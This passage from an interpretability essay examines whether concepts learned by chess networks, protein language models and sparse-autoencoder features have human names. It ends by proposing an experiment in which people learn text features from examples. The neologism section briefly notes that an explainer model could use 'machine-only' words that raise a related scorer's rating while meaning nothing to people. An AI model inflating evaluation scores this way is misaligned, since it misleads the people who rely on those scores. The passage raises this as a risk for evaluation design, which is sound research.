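The novelty filter can't settle this either, because it compares games, not the words players have for describing them. It would count a plan as novel if grandmasters rarely played it, even if they could easily describe it.

Much of what chess networks learn has a name. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

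### Protein features that experts can check

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as a text model predicts words. SAEs also work on these models, and the resulting features are useful here because biologists can check them against databases, known structures and, in principle, laboratory experiments, none of which depend on the model.

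Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each layer of the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein model. They compared the features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database, and counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5. They had to adjust the score because many features were much more specific than the labels. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its ordinary sensitivity would be 0.011, although it finds every domain in the test. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it.

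In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with at most 46 single neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched any of these biological labels, though hundreds tracked individual amino acids. Across all layers, fewer than 20% of features matched a label. A longer list of labels doesn't necessarily help much. *RumiFold* (2026) tested more than 9,000 labels, and 21.3% of the features from a newer protein model, ESM-C, matched one. The figure was 13.7% for RumiFold's own model and 1.1% for an untrained dictionary.

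The many features without a match do not necessarily represent unknown biology, because databases have gaps. One database of short functional patterns, or motifs, had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, whether or not they matched a label. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins, and the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. How well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot label correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well Claude could describe it. One feature without a label responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists had named but the database's labels did not include.

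The 0.72 isn't directly comparable with scores for text features. Claude predicted only a feature's highest activity in each protein, not where it occurred, and could consult the protein's database entry as well as the feature's description. The researchers also left out features that were strongly active on too few proteins.

Some apparent errors turned out to be labels missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature is active on a particular amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. Swiss-Prot labels this motif in every protein that strongly activated the feature except one, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the exception contains a Nudix motif. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for an enzyme domain called peptidase S1. A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say these sites still need validation.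 A follow-up paper, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025), reports at least 491 missing labels for protein shapes.

In the confirmed cases, features detected known concepts in proteins where nobody had recorded them. These cases show that a feature can be right when the reference labels are wrong, but none of them is a new motif. Better candidates for nameless concepts are the 615 features that Silberg and colleagues found to respond to consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental samples. The proteins that activate each feature share a structure that can be recognised without consulting the SAE, as the argument for a nameless concept requires. This does not establish whether biologists already have a word for each structure.

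Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, described features without using words. For each amino acid, they took 44 measurements of the surrounding stretch of protein, mostly of the shape of its backbone, and trained a classifier to predict from them where a feature is active. In the three layers they report, 84–94% of features had a statistically significant link to these measurements. But the measurements predicted most features' activity poorly, and only 5–18% of the linked features scored above 0.3 on a measure of precision for which chance is about 0.01 and a perfect score is 1.

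The measurements can also separate features that share a name. Four features had the same InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each was active on a different part of the domain. After seeing the four patterns on a protein's structure, Setlur and colleagues could describe them in ordinary terms, such as the middle third of a region rich in helices. Another AI system predicted most of the structures they used, so the check isn't fully independent of machine learning, though a small test with experimentally determined structures supported the results.

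External checks can also raise doubts about a feature with a good name. Researchers had linked a feature of the DNA model Evo 2 to prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial ones. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, includes a test of this feature on other genomes. In some, the feature's activity cleanly matched the prophages, but in others it was noisy or appeared elsewhere.

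A laboratory could go further than a database and test a feature that nobody has described. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that features linked to heat resistance in small antibodies were active on some amino acids with no known stabilising role. Replacing those amino acids and measuring the antibody's melting temperature would show whether they affect heat resistance, even if nobody could say what they have in common. Text features have no equivalent measurement, and the nearest substitute is to test whether people can learn to recognise a feature's cases.

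### Words that a model learns and then defines

The proposal to coin new words for machine concepts leads to another kind of test. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and teach the model its meaning from examples. Each example is an ordinary question followed by "Give me a {new word} answer", with one response that shows the concept and a default response that doesn't. Training changes only the new word's input vector, so the researchers can still ask the model in English what the word means.

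They check these definitions with a "plug-in evaluation", in which they replace the new word in the prompt with the model's own definition and see whether the answers change in the same way. For each concept, they score the model's answers and compute

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{prompt}} - s_{\text{default}}}{s_{\text{examples}} - s_{\text{default}}}$$

where the three scores are for answers to the prompt being tested, the model's default answers and the training examples. A prompt that changes nothing closes 0% of the gap, and one that matches the examples closes 100%. The results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 100 new questions were:

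| Concept | New word | Model's long definition | Model's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the definitions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, though Gemma had never trained on definitions of those words. The most useful result for judging nameless concepts is an exception. The word for frequent use of "like" worked almost perfectly, but Gemma's definition of it closed only a third of the gap. The phrase "uses the word 'like' a lot" describes the concept completely, but Gemma did not find it, so the difference between the two results does not show that the concept is beyond words.

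A definition can also work on the model without being a good definition for people. One of Gemma's definitions of the word for wrong answers mentions "truncated sentences, missing words, or simply a random assortment of characters". A person would expect broken text, but the training examples were intentionally incorrect answers.

In the most extreme case, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". The definition of resisting description used earlier depends on the reader, so "lack" is a fairly good description of brevity for these two models but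 a poor one for people. Both models come from Google, so they may share the quirk for reasons that don't apply to other models.

The concept behind "lack" still has an ordinary name, because "short" expresses the same thing. But the example shows a risk in letting models both write and score feature descriptions. An explainer could use a word that helps a related scorer but means nothing to people, and the score would then overstate how well the feature is described.

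The researchers chose every concept in the table and could name each one in advance. In another experiment, they came closer to a concept without a name by training a new word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. This definition is exact, but it gives a person little idea of which responses qualify. Using the new word in a prompt worked, both alone and combined with words for short and numerical answers, whereas putting examples in the prompt generally failed.

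The same method could be applied to poorly described SAE features. Researchers would amplify a feature, collect the text the model writes and train a new word on it. If the word reproduced the effect and none of the model's definitions did, the feature would merit further study. The case of "like" shows why people would then have to search for an ordinary phrase themselves.

### Teaching people a text feature

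No published study seems to have taught people a poorly described language-model feature from examples alone and then tested them on new text, though some come close. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent two hours with a tool that shows a text classifier's features and examples that activate them. They looked for features linked to particular labels or to mistakes, but the study tested the tool, not whether participants had learned any feature. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test does measure recognition, but people saw only five snippets at a time and had no chance to learn. The vision task described earlier, in which people judge new images from examples, is a more suitable template for such a study. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) illustrates a version that also includes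 images with the opposite effect on the unit.

A version for text could start with features that pass the checks for stability and a specific causal effect, but that strong explainers describe badly even with evidence from both inputs and outputs. Each learner would sort 200 snippets into active and inactive, with feedback after each one, which would take about half an hour at ten seconds a snippet. The learner would then sort 100 new snippets without feedback. Guessing would give 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of five, so even one learner who got 70 right would be far above chance.

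The choice of inactive snippets matters most, because if they were random, people could succeed by learning only the general topic. Many of them should therefore be near misses on which a similar feature is active. Near misses would also expose faulty features like the invented colour-word feature. Researchers should also report the score of a simple program that classifies each new snippet by comparing it with the training snippets. If the program does as well as the learners, the learners may be relying on surface resemblance.

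New readers would then try the same 100 snippets with only the rules that the learners wrote down. A single bad rule proves little, so specialists and the best available language models should also see the training snippets and write rules of their own. The comparison that counts is

$$G = A_{\text{examples}} - \max_{r} A_{r}$$

where $A_{\text{examples}}$ is the average accuracy of people who learned from examples and $A_r$ is the average accuracy of new readers who have only rule $r$. Choosing the best rule and measuring its accuracy should use different snippets, because the best of many rules will partly be a lucky one. The new readers also need practice at sorting snippets for some other feature. Otherwise $G$ would partly measure how familiar people were with the task.

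A large $G$ alone wouldn't show that a concept is nameless, because examples also help with concepts that have names. If a feature tracked sarcasm, people could learn it from examples, and a definition that avoided the word "sarcasm" might help new readers very little. But the word itself would probably help them a great deal, because they already know the concept. The experiment should therefore include some features like this as controls, and measure how much adding the word to the definition helps. A nameless concept should give the same results as sarcasm does without the word, and nobody should be able to supply a word that closes the gap.

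Other controls would guard against the chess study's mistakes. Some learners would study snippets with shuffled labels, and they should score about 50% on the test. Others would study one feature and be tested on another, which would measure any general skill at guessing what SAE features respond to. Testing learners on features from an SAE trained on random inputs would show how often people seem to learn a pattern that isn't there.

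Language models could cheaply screen features before people study them. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the concept quite well, while Gemma 3 4B did much worse. A strong model could try to learn thousands of features this way, then write rules for a second copy of itself to apply. People would need to study only the features that the model learned from examples but its copy couldn't identify from the rules.

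In a convincing result, learners might score 85% on near misses, readers of the best rule 55%, and people given shuffled or mismatched training close to 50%. New learners should get similar scores on the matching feature from another SAE. The trained learners should also be able to pick out unlabeled text that the model wrote while researchers amplified the feature. That would link what people had learned to something the model uses, and the feature would be a real counterpart to the invented dialogue feature.
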